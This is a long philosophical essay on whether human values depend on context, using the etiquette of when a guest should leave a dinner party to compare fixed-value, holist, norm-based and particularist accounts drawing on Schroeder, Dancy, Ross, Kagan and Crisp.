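# How human values depend on context, with the norms for leaving social events as the example

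## The question, and the case of leaving a gathering

Human values depend on context in that a small change in the situation can reverse a person's judgement of what to do. Moral philosophers, social psychologists and choice theorists (who study what makes a set of preferences consistent) explain this differently. Some say that only the facts have changed. Others point to the reasons for acting, the customs of the group, or the values themselves, which may be less settled than people suppose. Which explanation is right affects whether general principles can guide conduct, and whether anyone can write down a person's values well enough for somebody else to act on them.

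Leaving a social event is a convenient example because the stakes are low, nearly everyone has done it, and the details are easy to vary one at a time.

### One dinner and eight variants

Six people are having dinner at a friend's home on a weeknight. At nine o'clock they have finished the main course, dessert is still in the kitchen, and one guest is tired and wants to go home. By common British and American standards, the guest should stay a while. *How long do you have to stay at a party?*, by the invitations company Evite, calls leaving before dessert a major faux pas and advises guests to stay for the whole dinner and slightly longer. Each of the first five variants changes one detail of this scene in a way that may make it right to leave.

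1. It is midnight. The time has changed, and other things have changed with it: dessert is long finished and the host has to get up in the morning. Thomas Blaikie, a British columnist on manners, told guests to leave by 10:30pm on a weeknight and 11:15pm at a weekend, according to Marie Claire's *The Exact Time You Should Leave a Dinner Party*.
2. The host is yawning. It is still nine, but the guest now has evidence of what the host wants. An advice column in the drinks magazine VinePair treats a yawn, or a "thank you so much for a lovely evening", as a sign that it is probably safe to go.
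3. There are sixty guests. The number has changed. One departure from a table of six is conspicuous and may break up the conversation, while at a party of sixty the host may not notice it until the next day.
4. Other guests have just left. Their going alters what the host expects of those who remain. Joyce Eisenberg and Ellen Scolnic, in WHYY's *How to leave a party early and still be a good person*, write that they never want to be the first to go, so they watch for other couples leaving.
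5. The invitation gave an end time of nine. Expectations have changed again, this time because the host fixed them beforehand. Eisenberg and Scolnic remark that hosts rarely do this except for a small child's birthday party. Where the host has done it, the guest who stays on is the one who may be imposing.

The remaining three variants start from the same dinner at midnight, when it would usually be better for the guest to leave, but in each it may be right to stay.

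6. The guest of honour has not left. What matters here is a role. Emily Post's *Etiquette Throwback 1922*, a reprint of the American writer's advice on formal dinners, recalls a time when the guest of honour had to leave first and everyone else "used to sit on and on", however late it became.
7. The host is grieving, and the guest is the only friend the host has. The relationship has changed. The guest is as tired as before and the hour is as late, but going home now means leaving the host alone with the loss.
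8. The guest promised to help clear up. VinePair puts the cleaning entirely on the host, so a guest who promised nothing can leave the dishes with a clear conscience. A guest who gave their word should stay until the work is done, unless the host lets them off.

The etiquette writers quoted here work in the United States and Britain. Their columns show what some people teach as polite but are poor evidence of what most people do, and readers from elsewhere may reject several of the verdicts. Customs also differ within groups. Eisenberg waits for dessert before leaving, even if a slow kitchen keeps her past midnight, whereas Scolnic leaves once the first couples do. Hosts differ too. In The Lady's *Modern Manners 20th October*, Blaikie writes that some feel rejected when their guests leave, while others cannot wait for them to go. These differences don't undermine the pattern, because even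 a group whose members reject every verdict above probably has its own details that turn staying from a courtesy into a burden.

### The terms, applied to the case

A value is something a person treats as worth having, doing or protecting. Several apply to the tired guest, including rest, friendship with the host and keeping promises. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts personal values into ten broad kinds, holds that values, unlike norms, apply across specific actions and situations (Schwartz, 2022). Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics, and with friends or strangers (European Social Survey, 2023).

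A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. "Stay until the guest of honour has gone" is a norm, and a person can value friendship without ever having heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, and says these can differ between members and situations. Variation by role and setting is therefore part of the concept of a norm. Shared expectations sustain these rules. The same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform on condition that they expect others to conform and to think that one ought to.

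A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. The guest may have a reason to leave because they are tired, and a reason to stay because the host spent the afternoon making dessert. Philosophers call such reasons pro tanto, meaning that each counts to some extent but others can outweigh it. The encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone present, which is a reason not to. The verdict is the overall judgement of what one should do, given all such reasons. The context is everything about the situation that can affect that judgement, including the time, the place, the roles and relationships of those present, and the other options. A reversal occurs when a small change in the situation changes the verdict.

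The verdict on an act also depends on whose information counts. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined a person who will badly burn a neighbour by flipping a light switch, through a coincidence nobody could foresee. Given all the facts, the person ought to leave the switch alone, but given what they know, they may flip it. Similarly, if a dinner host has a migraine and hides it well, a guest who stays for dessert is doing the wrong thing given all the facts but the right thing given what the guest can see. If the host's partner then mentions the migraine to the guest, staying is wrong even by what the guest knows, although the host's condition has not changed.

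### What a reversal can show

A change of verdict has at least three possible explanations, and the eight variants do not all call for the same one.

The guest may have the same values as before but new facts to apply them to. The yawning host is the clearest example. A guest who wants the host to enjoy the evening stays as long as that helps, and leaves when the yawns suggest it no longer does.

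A different norm may apply. Post reports that by 1922 the rule about the guest of honour had loosened. If the hour was late, another lady could rise first without seeming ill-mannered, and only a stranger or "an elderly lady of distinction" had real precedence. A guest who had to stay at midnight under the old rule could leave under the new one, even with the same people in the same room. Norms also differ between groups. *Why Moral Progress is Annoying* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) describes a traveller who finds even ordering in a restaurant tiring because the norms she has absorbed do not match those of the people around her, and a child who discovers on a first night at a friend's house that other families have different rules.

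Or the guest's values may have changed. Someone who valued company more than sleep at twenty-five may value sleep more at forty-five, and so leave at nine from a dinner that is otherwise like the ones they went to when they were younger.

The three explanations are hard to tell apart, because norms are themselves facts about a group. If people in this circle feel insulted when a guest leaves before dessert, then a guest who wants to avoid hurting the host has a reason to stay. The difference in norms is then a new fact that bears on a value the guest already held. The two explanations differ when the guest would follow the rule even if nobody minded a breach. Westra and Kelly give some reason to think that people often do this. They argue that humans have a "norm psychology", a set of mental mechanisms that keeps their behavior in line with local rules, often without their awareness, whether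 those rules are just or unjust, serious or silly.

A genuine change of value is the hardest of the three to establish. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* describes a 1939 critique of ethical relativism by the psychologist Karl Duncker. Duncker argued that one has to check that a practice means the same thing to two groups before concluding that they value it differently. His example was interest on loans. In Biblical times people mostly borrowed out of vital need, and a lender who took interest was exploiting that need. Under capitalism borrowers use loans as capital for profitable production, and the lender takes a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that these were two kinds of money-lending, each with its own valuation, and that nobody had shown a change in the underlying ethics. The meaning of leaving a dinner can vary too, since a guest who leaves at nine can seem to prefer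 being elsewhere, while one who leaves at midnight can be letting the host sleep.

Ragsdale also found evidence for this in his own research, where he asked people to explain the value words they had ranked in a standard questionnaire. The meaning of a word tended to shift with its rank. One person who put equality first meant something very different by it from another who put it last, so different rankings don't necessarily show different values. But Duncker's argument becomes impossible to refute if every difference in valuation counts as proof of a difference in meaning. No observation could then show that a value had changed, even in the forty-five-year-old who has come to love sleep. The argument is convincing only when someone can say what the act means to each person without relying on how that person judges it.

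### Three ways for values to be stable

When people ask whether values are stable they may have any of three things in mind.

A verdict is stable if it is the same in every context. For example, a guest should not steal the host's silver, regardless of the time or how many people came. Judgements about when to leave are clearly not stable in this way.

A stable rule keeps the same mapping from contexts to verdicts. Post's text gives an example, "When one guest leaves, they all leave," though she exempts those still at the bridge tables. A guest who follows this rule may stay past nine on Tuesday, when nobody has left, and go at nine on Friday, when someone has. If *c* is a context and *f*(*c*) is the verdict in that context, the verdict is stable if *f*(*c*) is the same for every *c*, and the rule is stable if *f* stays the same while *c* varies. The same function can give different outputs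 for different inputs, so varying verdicts do not by themselves show that the rule has changed.

A stable ground is the same concern underlying the answers, and it can persist when the rule changes. A guest who cared about the hostess's comfort could have waited for the guest of honour to leave when leaving first would have offended her, and stopped waiting once it only kept her up late. The rule *f* changed because customs did, while the guest's concern stayed the same. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), who study how people and robots share social spaces, call something close to this the "spirit of a norm". Their example is of two adults telling crude jokes who would be expected to stop on walking into an elementary school. If they are there in summer to do maintenance, perhaps they need not stop, because the rule exists for the children's sake and there are no children to hear. Schwartz, writing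 about psychology, similarly says that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person, so someone can hold a value for years without it affecting a particular choice.

A person whose verdicts change with context may still have a stable rule or stable grounds, but may have neither. Given enough detail about each context, someone can always write a rule afterwards that fits every verdict the person has reached, so a proposed rule means little until it correctly predicts the person's next verdict. Claims about stable grounds have a similar problem, since "consideration for others" is vague enough to support both staying and leaving on almost any evening.

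### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views of these cases. The first is that the guest's values stay fixed, and each variant changes only the facts that determine which act serves them. The second, which philosophers call holism of reasons, is that the reasons themselves change, so a fact that counts against leaving in one setting may be irrelevant in another, or may favour leaving. The third explains the guest's verdict by local norms, meaning the group's rules for that kind of occasion, and can draw on research into how people actually take leave. The fourth is that many values are undecided until someone asks the question, and the guest works out an answer on the spot.

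Three questions divide the people who hold these views. The first is whether a single fixed ordering of preferences can account for every reversal, including those in which a person's ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer. The second, which calls for experiments, is how far people's conduct varies from one situation to the next, and how much of a person's character or values remains evident despite the variation. The third is whether anyone can write down context-dependent values or train a machine to learn them. *Societal and technological progress*, an essay on the safety of artificial intelligence, uses "specification gap" for the difference between people's context-dependent values and the simplified objective or rule that engineers can encode, and treats the gap as unavoidable. Arnold and Scheutz are more hopeful. They think a machine could learn the spirit of a norm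 if its designers combined training on data with common-sense inference, though they doubt that either would be enough alone.

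## The view that values stay fixed and only the facts change

On the simplest account of the dinner, the guest wants the same things at midnight as at nine o'clock, and only the circumstances differ. Similarly, a doctor who gives penicillin to one patient but withholds it from another who is allergic is trying to cure them both. A guest who always left at nine, however the host felt, would be someone who didn't care about the host. When people value something that depends on circumstances, such as another person's comfort, the same values must lead them to different decisions as circumstances change.

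This account also assumes less than its rivals. Everyone agrees that the facts change between nine and midnight, so we needn't suppose that the guest's values change too, unless the facts can't explain the guest's judgment about whether to leave. The account also fits how people argue. Two guests who disagree about leaving often disagree about whether the host is tired or just quiet, and once they settle that, they may well agree about what to do.

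### Instrumental and final value

Something has instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it leads to, and final value for a person who wants it for its own sake. To illustrate the difference, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't give any reason for hating pain. Most guests who wait for dessert do so partly for what it leads to, such as the host's pleasure. If waiting no longer pleases the host, it loses that instrumental value, even though the guest cares about the host as much as before.

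The main example in the paper is a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. She values being vaccinated only because she believes it makes flu less likely. The value of an outcome *o* is then its final value, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes the person cares about, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + Impact(*o*, *x*₂) + …

In its simple form, the impact of *o* on *x* reduces to a product:

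Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* given *o*) − *P*(*x* given not *o*)]

The left-hand bracket is how much the person prefers having *x* to not having it, and the right-hand bracket is how much *o* raises the probability of *x*. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6. If she were already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her, though she would dislike flu just as much.

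The same formula can favor staying at a dinner early in the evening and leaving later on. Suppose a contented host is worth 10 to the guest. At nine, staying raises the chance of a contented host from 30% to 90%, so staying is worth 6. At midnight, staying lowers that chance from 90% to 50%, so staying is worth −4. A contented host is still worth 10, and only the probabilities have changed. As de Font-Reaulx points out, these probabilities have to be causal. Guests may tend to stay late at parties where the host is happy anyway, but that correlation is not a reason to stay.

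### Ronnie, Bradley and the party

In *Slaves of the Passions*, the philosopher Mark Schroeder (2007) gives the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder's article *The Humean Theory of Reasons* sets out a principle that covers both men. A fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something they desire. Philosophers call such theories Humean, although Schroeder thinks there is a good case that Hume did not hold one.

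Schroeder treats Ronnie's love of dancing as a background condition, which has to hold for the dancing to be a reason but is not part of the reason. Other philosophers would include it in the reason, so that Ronnie's reason is "there will be dancing and Ronnie likes to dance". On that view, the two men have different reasons rather than a shared reason that points in opposite directions. The reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Schroeder has shown that the desire is outside the reason. People may leave their desires out of their deliberations only because those desires are obvious, just as someone explaining a fire mentions the spark and not the oxygen.

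Ronnie and Bradley are two people with different desires, but the dinner involves one guest at different times. To apply the principle to the guest, one has to keep the desire the same and change the facts. If the band cancels, Ronnie loses this reason to go to the party, though he loves dancing as much as ever. Several desires can also support the same reason. If a guest likes pudding and wants to please the host, both desires make dessert in the kitchen a reason to stay, and the second still does if the guest turns out to be full.

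### A model with fixed weights

Someone who holds that values stay fixed should be able to write down a formula whose weights never move. The following one is invented, as are all the numbers in it:

score for leaving = 1 × rest gained − 2 × hurt to the host − 1 × loss to the company

The guest should leave if the score is positive and stay if it is negative.

| Situation | Rest gained | Hurt to the host | Loss to the company | Score for leaving |
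|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine o'clock | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 − 6 − 3 = −5, so stay |
| Nine o'clock, host yawning | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, so leave |
| Nine o'clock, sixty guests | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so leave |
| Midnight | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so leave |
| Midnight, host grieving | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 − 10 − 1 = −5, so stay |

With the yawning host, the hurt is negative because the host would be relieved to see the guest leave, so the same weight of 2 that favoured staying now favours leaving. A small change in the hurt can also reverse the verdict. If rest is 4 and loss is 3, the guest should leave whenever the hurt is below 0.5, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the answer even though a larger fall from 3 to 1 does not.

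The weights stay the same only if the columns measure the right things. If the last term counted hours of company, the weight on an hour would have to fall as the evening went on, because the fourth hour together is usually worth less than the first. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, the economist Robin Hanson makes this point about water. People give little thought to another glass when water is plentiful, and would value it highly if water ran short. This need not mean that their values have changed. The schedule that gives the worth of the first hour, the second and so on stays fixed, and by midnight the guest is further along it.

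A promise to clear up is harder to fit into the model, because none of the three terms covers it. If the host would barely mind the guest leaving, the midnight score is still 4, yet the guest ought to stay. One could add a fourth term for broken promises, which would be zero in all the situations in the table.

This model should not be attributed to Schroeder, because he rejects the assumption behind it. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007), he calls that assumption Proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the act promotes that desire. He imagines an aunt who wants above all else to recreate a scene from a *Martha Stewart Living* catalogue on Mars. Proportionalism implies that she ought to start building a spacecraft in her backyard. It would also make the reason not to commit murder weaker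 for people whose desires give it little support.

He thinks instead that a weighty reason is one that people ought to give weight to, and that further facts can change how much weight they ought to give it. If you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, you have a good reason to believe that he stole it. That reason is weaker if Tom has an identical twin, but it recovers if the twins' mother says that the other twin is in Bangkok. Likewise, a host's yawn is a weaker reason to leave if the host was already yawning when the guests arrived. So on this view, the weights of a guest's reasons can change while the guest's desires stay the same.

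The reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions* argues that Schroeder can't easily reject Proportionalism. For Schroeder, an act promotes a desire if it makes the desired thing more likely than it already is. If the chance is already 50%, the desire gives a reason for an act that raises it to 51% but none for an act that lowers it to 49%. For any two acts that differ in how well they promote a desire, there is some starting chance at which the desire gives a reason for one and not the other. This establishes which reason is stronger in such cases but not by how much, so it doesn't establish the multiplication in the model. The reviewer also objects that without Proportionalism, desires offer almost no guidance when reasons conflict. This objection matters more for the dinner, where the reasons nearly always conflict. Using constant desires to explain the guest's verdicts, and not only the guest's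 reasons, probably requires something like fixed weights.

### Predicting values that nobody has expressed

The main argument of de Font-Reaulx's paper is that if people value some things as means to others, knowing a few of their values should make it possible to predict more. He is interested in how an AI system could learn what people care about. Most methods infer a person's values from their behaviour, but people never get the chance to show their attitude towards many things. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

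Such inferences run in both directions. If we see Miriam at the clinic, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid flu. We can also infer that she will want the vaccine from knowing that she dreads flu and trusts the vaccine. He concludes that a system able to reason from one value to another could predict how people would feel about things that have never happened, including new kinds of catastrophe. Statistical methods such as Spotify's can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band, but he expects them to fail where there are no precedents or where the situation is highly personal. He also objects to representing values as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, because it can show that Miriam values both vaccination and health but not that she values vaccination because she values health.

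The dinner shows why this would be useful. Someone who knew that a guest stayed at nine to please the host could make a decent guess about what the guest would do at midnight, but knowing only that the guest stayed would not be enough.

But the paper's successful predictions were easy to make. Hardly anybody wants a scorpion in the bedroom or a global catastrophe, so one can guess right while knowing almost nothing about the person. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience studies that explain motivation by computations of expected value. He takes them to support the idea that people derive the value of means from the value of ends, but the ends could still change from one context to another. Different values can also produce the same behaviour. A man who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. A guest who stays may care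 about the host, fear seeming rude, or hope for dessert.

### A friend's hurt and a colleague's

The view that values are fixed is weakest where the same effect seems to matter more with one person than with another. Suppose a guest leaves a colleague's dinner early but stays at a close friend's, although on both nights leaving early would bring the guest 6 units of rest, harm the other guests by 1 and hurt the host by 2. If *w* is the weight on the host's hurt, the score for leaving is 6 − 2*w* − 1, or 5 − 2*w*, on both nights. Leaving the colleague's dinner requires a *w* below 2.5 and staying at the friend's requires one above 2.5, so no single weight can explain both choices.

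Friends are often hurt more than colleagues because they expect more, but that doesn't explain cases where the hurt is the same. One could also treat hurting a friend and hurting a colleague as separate outcomes, each with its own fixed weight, a move choice theorists call redescription. Philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think that reasons change with context, would see no need to keep the weight constant.

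The remaining option is to look for a deeper value that applies at both dinners. In *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder describes this kind of explanation. Al has promised to meet Rose for lunch at a diner, and Andy has promised to visit his sick mother in hospital. At noon they have reasons to go to different places, but both reasons come from a shared reason to keep their promises. Larry has a reason to look after his infant daughter that strangers lack, but everyone has a reason to look after whatever children they bring into the world. Perhaps, then, everyone has a reason to stand by whatever friends they have. The weight on hurt can stay at 2, which gives a score of 1 for leaving the colleague. A new term for letting down a friend subtracts another 2 at the friend's dinner, which brings the score there to −1.

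Schroeder insists, however, that anyone who appeals to a shared reason must say what it is. For keeping promises he offers two: breaking them tends to destroy their usefulness, and it is a breach of trust. But he doubts that people can always identify a shared reason. Brett wants to finish a doctorate in philosophy and also to become a rock star, so he has a reason to work on his dissertation and a reason to record an album. Schroeder knows of no single fact that counts in favour of both, and says that nobody has given him a satisfactory one. It would be circular to reply that the shared reason is that there is a reason for people to do what they want.

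One possible explanation for the two dinners is that the friend has relied on the guest for years. If so, a colleague who has relied on the guest for just as long should matter as much, and a friend of two weeks should matter less. If the guest stays for the new friend as well, the explanation is wrong.

### When a value seems to have changed

People make similar appeals to deeper values when someone's priorities appear to have changed over the years. In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation, Hanson argues that people pick up their values quickly and carelessly, from sources such as parents and films, so they should be willing to revise them. They can look for inconsistencies between their choices in similar cases, or examine what a value leads to and back away from it if the results are horrible. They have to hold some values constant while they examine others, but he thinks the same is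 true of beliefs. He admits that someone who wants the blue pen today and the red one tomorrow could insist that their values just depend on context, which would leave no inconsistency to correct.

Callard thinks such methods change very little. She loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom, but noticing the conflict doesn't tell her which to give up. To decide, she must rely on some further value she isn't questioning. She thinks people change their values more deeply by coming to appreciate something they already dimly care about, which then makes other things matter less to them. For example, she collected books at school, and in college she realised that what she really liked was the ideas in them.

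Hanson and Callard disagree about how to describe a change in Hanson. He says he used to pursue the usual markers of status and now cares less about them. Callard replies that he still cares about status a great deal, but only when he gets it for something good, such as having insights. Hanson answers that valuing a thing only under certain conditions is a way of valuing it less. Both descriptions fit what he has told her, and it is hard to think of anything he might do that would fit only one. Callard also thinks his values changed, since in her view he came to care more fundamentally about insight. Hanson remarks that standard decision theory assumes constant values, but real ones change. The fixed-value account of the dinner is compatible with such changes, because it only requires the guest's values to stay the same from nine until midnight.

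Another of Hanson's examples is a more serious problem for this view. He had long valued both libertarian policy and a culture's ability to survive, without ranking them, because he assumed that they went together. He had to decide how much each mattered only when he came to think that they conflicted. The model requires every value to have a weight from the start, but a guest who has never had to choose between sleep and a friend's feelings may not have given them weights.

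### Checking for a deeper value

Anyone can make deeper values fit past verdicts, just as they can make a rule fit, by adding a new term for each variant of the dinner. The term for broken promises looks suspicious because it applies to only one of the eight variants. But people keep promises in many other settings, as Al does when he goes to the diner, and this supports the term.

Other proposed values need similar support. If loyalty keeps a guest at a friend's table, it should also lead them to visit that friend in hospital, and it should weaken if the two fall out. The numbers also need a source independent of the verdict. One could ask hosts how hurt they were when a guest left early, and only then look at what the guests did. If the friend and the colleague report the same hurt, nobody can defend the single weight by claiming that the friend must have minded more.

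Another way to protect a claim about someone's values from contrary evidence is to suppose that the person had a false belief. A guest who stays despite the host's yawns may not care about the host, or may think the wine caused the yawning. De Font-Reaulx suggests using what one already knows about the person to choose between such explanations. If Ben, the man with the anchovies, is known to hate them, he probably picked up the can by mistake. Similarly, a guest who has always been considerate probably misread the yawns, provided that the evidence of consideration comes from other occasions.

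Checks like these can count against a particular value proposed for a particular guest, but they can't refute the general claim that some constant value lies behind every reversal, because its defenders can respond to each failure by proposing another value.

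## The view that reasons themselves change with context

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons themselves change from one situation to another, so he would not look for a constant value behind the guest's decisions. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend and then discover that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to take the book to the library.

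Dancy calls this view the holism of reasons: a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against the act, in another. He defends it in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. For example, the fact that everyone else has gone home from a dinner is usually a reason to leave, because the host is probably waiting to go to bed. If the host is grieving, the same fact is a reason to stay, because the host would otherwise be alone.

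The opposing view, atomism, is that a fact which is a reason in one case is a reason in every case, and always on the same side. Atomists can accept all the reversals at the dinner, since a stronger reason can outweigh one that never changes. They may therefore agree with holists about when the guest should leave and disagree only about why. If a funny joke will embarrass someone, an atomist says that the humour still counts in favour of telling it, but not enough. A holist can say that the humour doesn't count at all, because the joke is at someone's expense.

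Dancy's clearest examples come from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to believe it is red. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest if the law interferes in private life where it has no business. Dancy infers that moral reasons probably vary too, since it would be strange if they worked differently from other reasons, and nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. This is only a presumption, and much of the argument against him is about whether some moral reasons are exceptions.

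### Ross and the earlier history

Parts of this view go back to Aristotle, who wrote that generalisations in ethics hold only "for the most part", and that judging a particular case depends on something like perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), by Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, also mentions A. C. Ewing, who on some readings argued in 1929 that morality has no principles, because the only two plausible sets of principles both fail.

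W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, took a more moderate position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several prima facie duties, including duties to keep promises, to show gratitude, to be just and not to harm others. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it, and Ross did not think that any exact principle could settle which is weightier. He was a generalist about reasons, but not about verdicts. He would say that a guest's promise to help clear up is always some reason to stay, but that whether the guest should stay is a matter of judgement.

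Dancy agrees with Ross about verdicts but not about reasons. If someone promises not to keep their next three promises, then having promised to do any of those three things seems to be a reason not to do it. The example is contrived, but if Ross's claim is that a promise always counts in favour of doing what was promised, one exception refutes it.

### Facts that affect other reasons

If reasons vary, something about the situation must explain why. Dancy distinguishes a fact that counts for or against an act, which he calls a favourer, from facts that affect whether or how much it counts. My promise to do something favours doing it, but the promise would give me no reason if someone had forced me to make it. The absence of duress does not itself favour the act, but it allows the promise to do so, and Dancy calls it an enabler.

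| Role | What the fact does | Example at the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts for or against an act | Dessert is still in the kitchen, so the guest has a reason to stay |
| Enabler | Allows another fact to count | The host made the dessert for tonight, and not for a school fair tomorrow |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from counting | The guest promised to clear up, but the host has released the guest from the promise |
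| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | The guest is tired and has to drive home |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | The guest is tired but can sleep late tomorrow |

Schroeder makes the same kind of distinction when he treats Ronnie's love of dancing as a condition for the reason and not part of it. Many philosophers reject this distinction. Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have each proposed that the favourer, the enablers and the absence of disablers are all parts of one larger reason. The guest's whole reason to stay would then be that there is dessert in the kitchen, which the host made for tonight and still wants to serve, and so on. This larger reason might never vary, even though its parts do. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Ridge and McKeever report the worry that a reason this large would seldom occur twice. It would also be hard to maintain that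 people act for their reasons, because a guest who waits for dessert has probably never thought about school fairs.

### Why reasons may not add up

Ross thought that people can see from one case that a promise counts, and immediately grasp that promises count everywhere. Dancy asks what they could see in one case that would show this. The usual answer is that a feature matters if it would decide the issue as the only feature that mattered. Dancy objects that every feature passes this test. He compares it to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

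In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised a similar assumption. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. To find out whether killing is worse than letting die, for instance, they describe a killing and a letting die that are otherwise alike. If people judge the two differently, the philosophers conclude that the factor matters in general, and if people judge them alike, that it never does. Kagan pointed out that these conclusions follow only if each factor contributes separately and the verdict is the sum of those contributions.

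Suppose a guest has promised to stay and help the host clear up. Let *m* be how much the help matters to the host, and let *v* be 1 if the guest promised freely and 0 if the host bullied the guest into it. If the strength of the reason to stay is *m* × *v*, raising *m* from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the reason for a guest who promised freely and nothing for a bullied guest. Someone who compared only bullied guests would wrongly conclude that the host's need for help never affects the reason to keep a promise.

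The fixed-weight model of the dinner adds up rest, hurt and loss of company, and Kagan attacked the assumption that factors combine by addition. But the model's defenders could add a term that multiplies two factors and keep the weights fixed. A rule that multiplies factors is as general as one that adds them, so Kagan's argument undermines a way of testing principles but doesn't show that there are no principles.

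### Default reasons

If any fact can be a reason in the right setting, it is hard to say what is special about promises or pain. The colour of a guest's socks could be a reason to stay if the host has asked everyone in red socks to wash the dishes. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, call this problem a flattening of the moral landscape.

Dancy responds that some facts are reasons by default, meaning that they count unless something stops them, whereas other facts count only if something makes them. When pain is bad, nothing further has to explain why, but when it isn't bad, something does. A fact about someone's socks needs such an explanation only when it does count as a reason. The fact that leaving would hurt the host is therefore a default reason to stay, though it may not be a reason in some odd cases.

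Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that if default reasons depend on what is normal, "normal" can't mean "frequent". How often a default reason counts then depends on what the world happens to contain, and no theory of reasons should try to settle that. He concludes that default reasons don't favour particularism over its rivals. McKeever and Ridge are more critical, arguing that nearly every way of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons is either implausible or too weak to stop the flattening, and that particularists would do better to deny that just any fact can be a reason.

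### From holism to particularism

Holism is the view that no fact has to be the same reason everywhere. Particularists use it to argue that morality doesn't need principles such as "breaking a promise always counts against an act", which imply that a fact is the same reason wherever it occurs. In its boldest form, particularism is the view that there are no true general moral principles. Dancy prefers a more cautious version, on which there may be some principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them.

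McKeever and Ridge reply that a philosopher can be a holist and still believe in principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions. For example, one could hold the principle that a promise to stay is a reason to stay unless the host extracted it by threats or has since released the guest. The promise is then a reason in some cases and not in others, as holists claim, but the principle is still general. They think Kant had a principle of this kind. In their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

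Dancy answers, first, that each time someone adds an exception, a critic can think of another, with no obvious point at which this must stop. If it did stop, the result would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in the case, and he sees no ground for demanding a guarantee. The fact that the host made no threats does not favour staying. Second, he says that if reasons vary as he thinks, any true principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious.

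McKeever and Ridge are right that holism doesn't rule out principles, since one consistent principle with exceptions is enough to show this. But holism can't settle whether the exceptions ever end, and that question remains open. Disagreement in the history of ethics can't settle it either, because people disagree about many questions that have answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* nevertheless describes the failure of brilliant philosophers to agree on any principles as one of the main motives for particularism.

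Particularists also have to explain how the reasons in a case produce a verdict. They think no finite formula can do this, but they also explain what a reason is by saying that it "counts in favour" of an act. Ridge and McKeever summarise Berker's objection in *Particular Reasons* (2007) that it is hard to know what this phrase means if no one can state how reasons lead to a verdict. If particularists accept a formula to make sense of the phrase, they commit themselves to many principles without exceptions.

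### Crisp and reasons that never vary

Crisp accepts that everyday reasons vary but thinks the ultimate ones do not. On his view, having borrowed a book is a reason to return it to the lender only because doing so is usually just. If the lender stole it from a library, the just thing is to return it to the library. Ross made a similar distinction between underived duties, such as keeping promises, and duties derived from them, such as Al's duty to meet Rose at the diner as he promised.

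Crisp thinks the constant reasons come from the virtues. If an act is generous, honest, just or thoughtful, that always counts in its favour. So the tired guest should always give some weight to what would be considerate, and the yawns and the grief only determine whether going or staying is considerate. This is close to the view that values stay fixed and only the facts change, but Crisp's claim is about what the guest has reason to do, whatever the guest wants.

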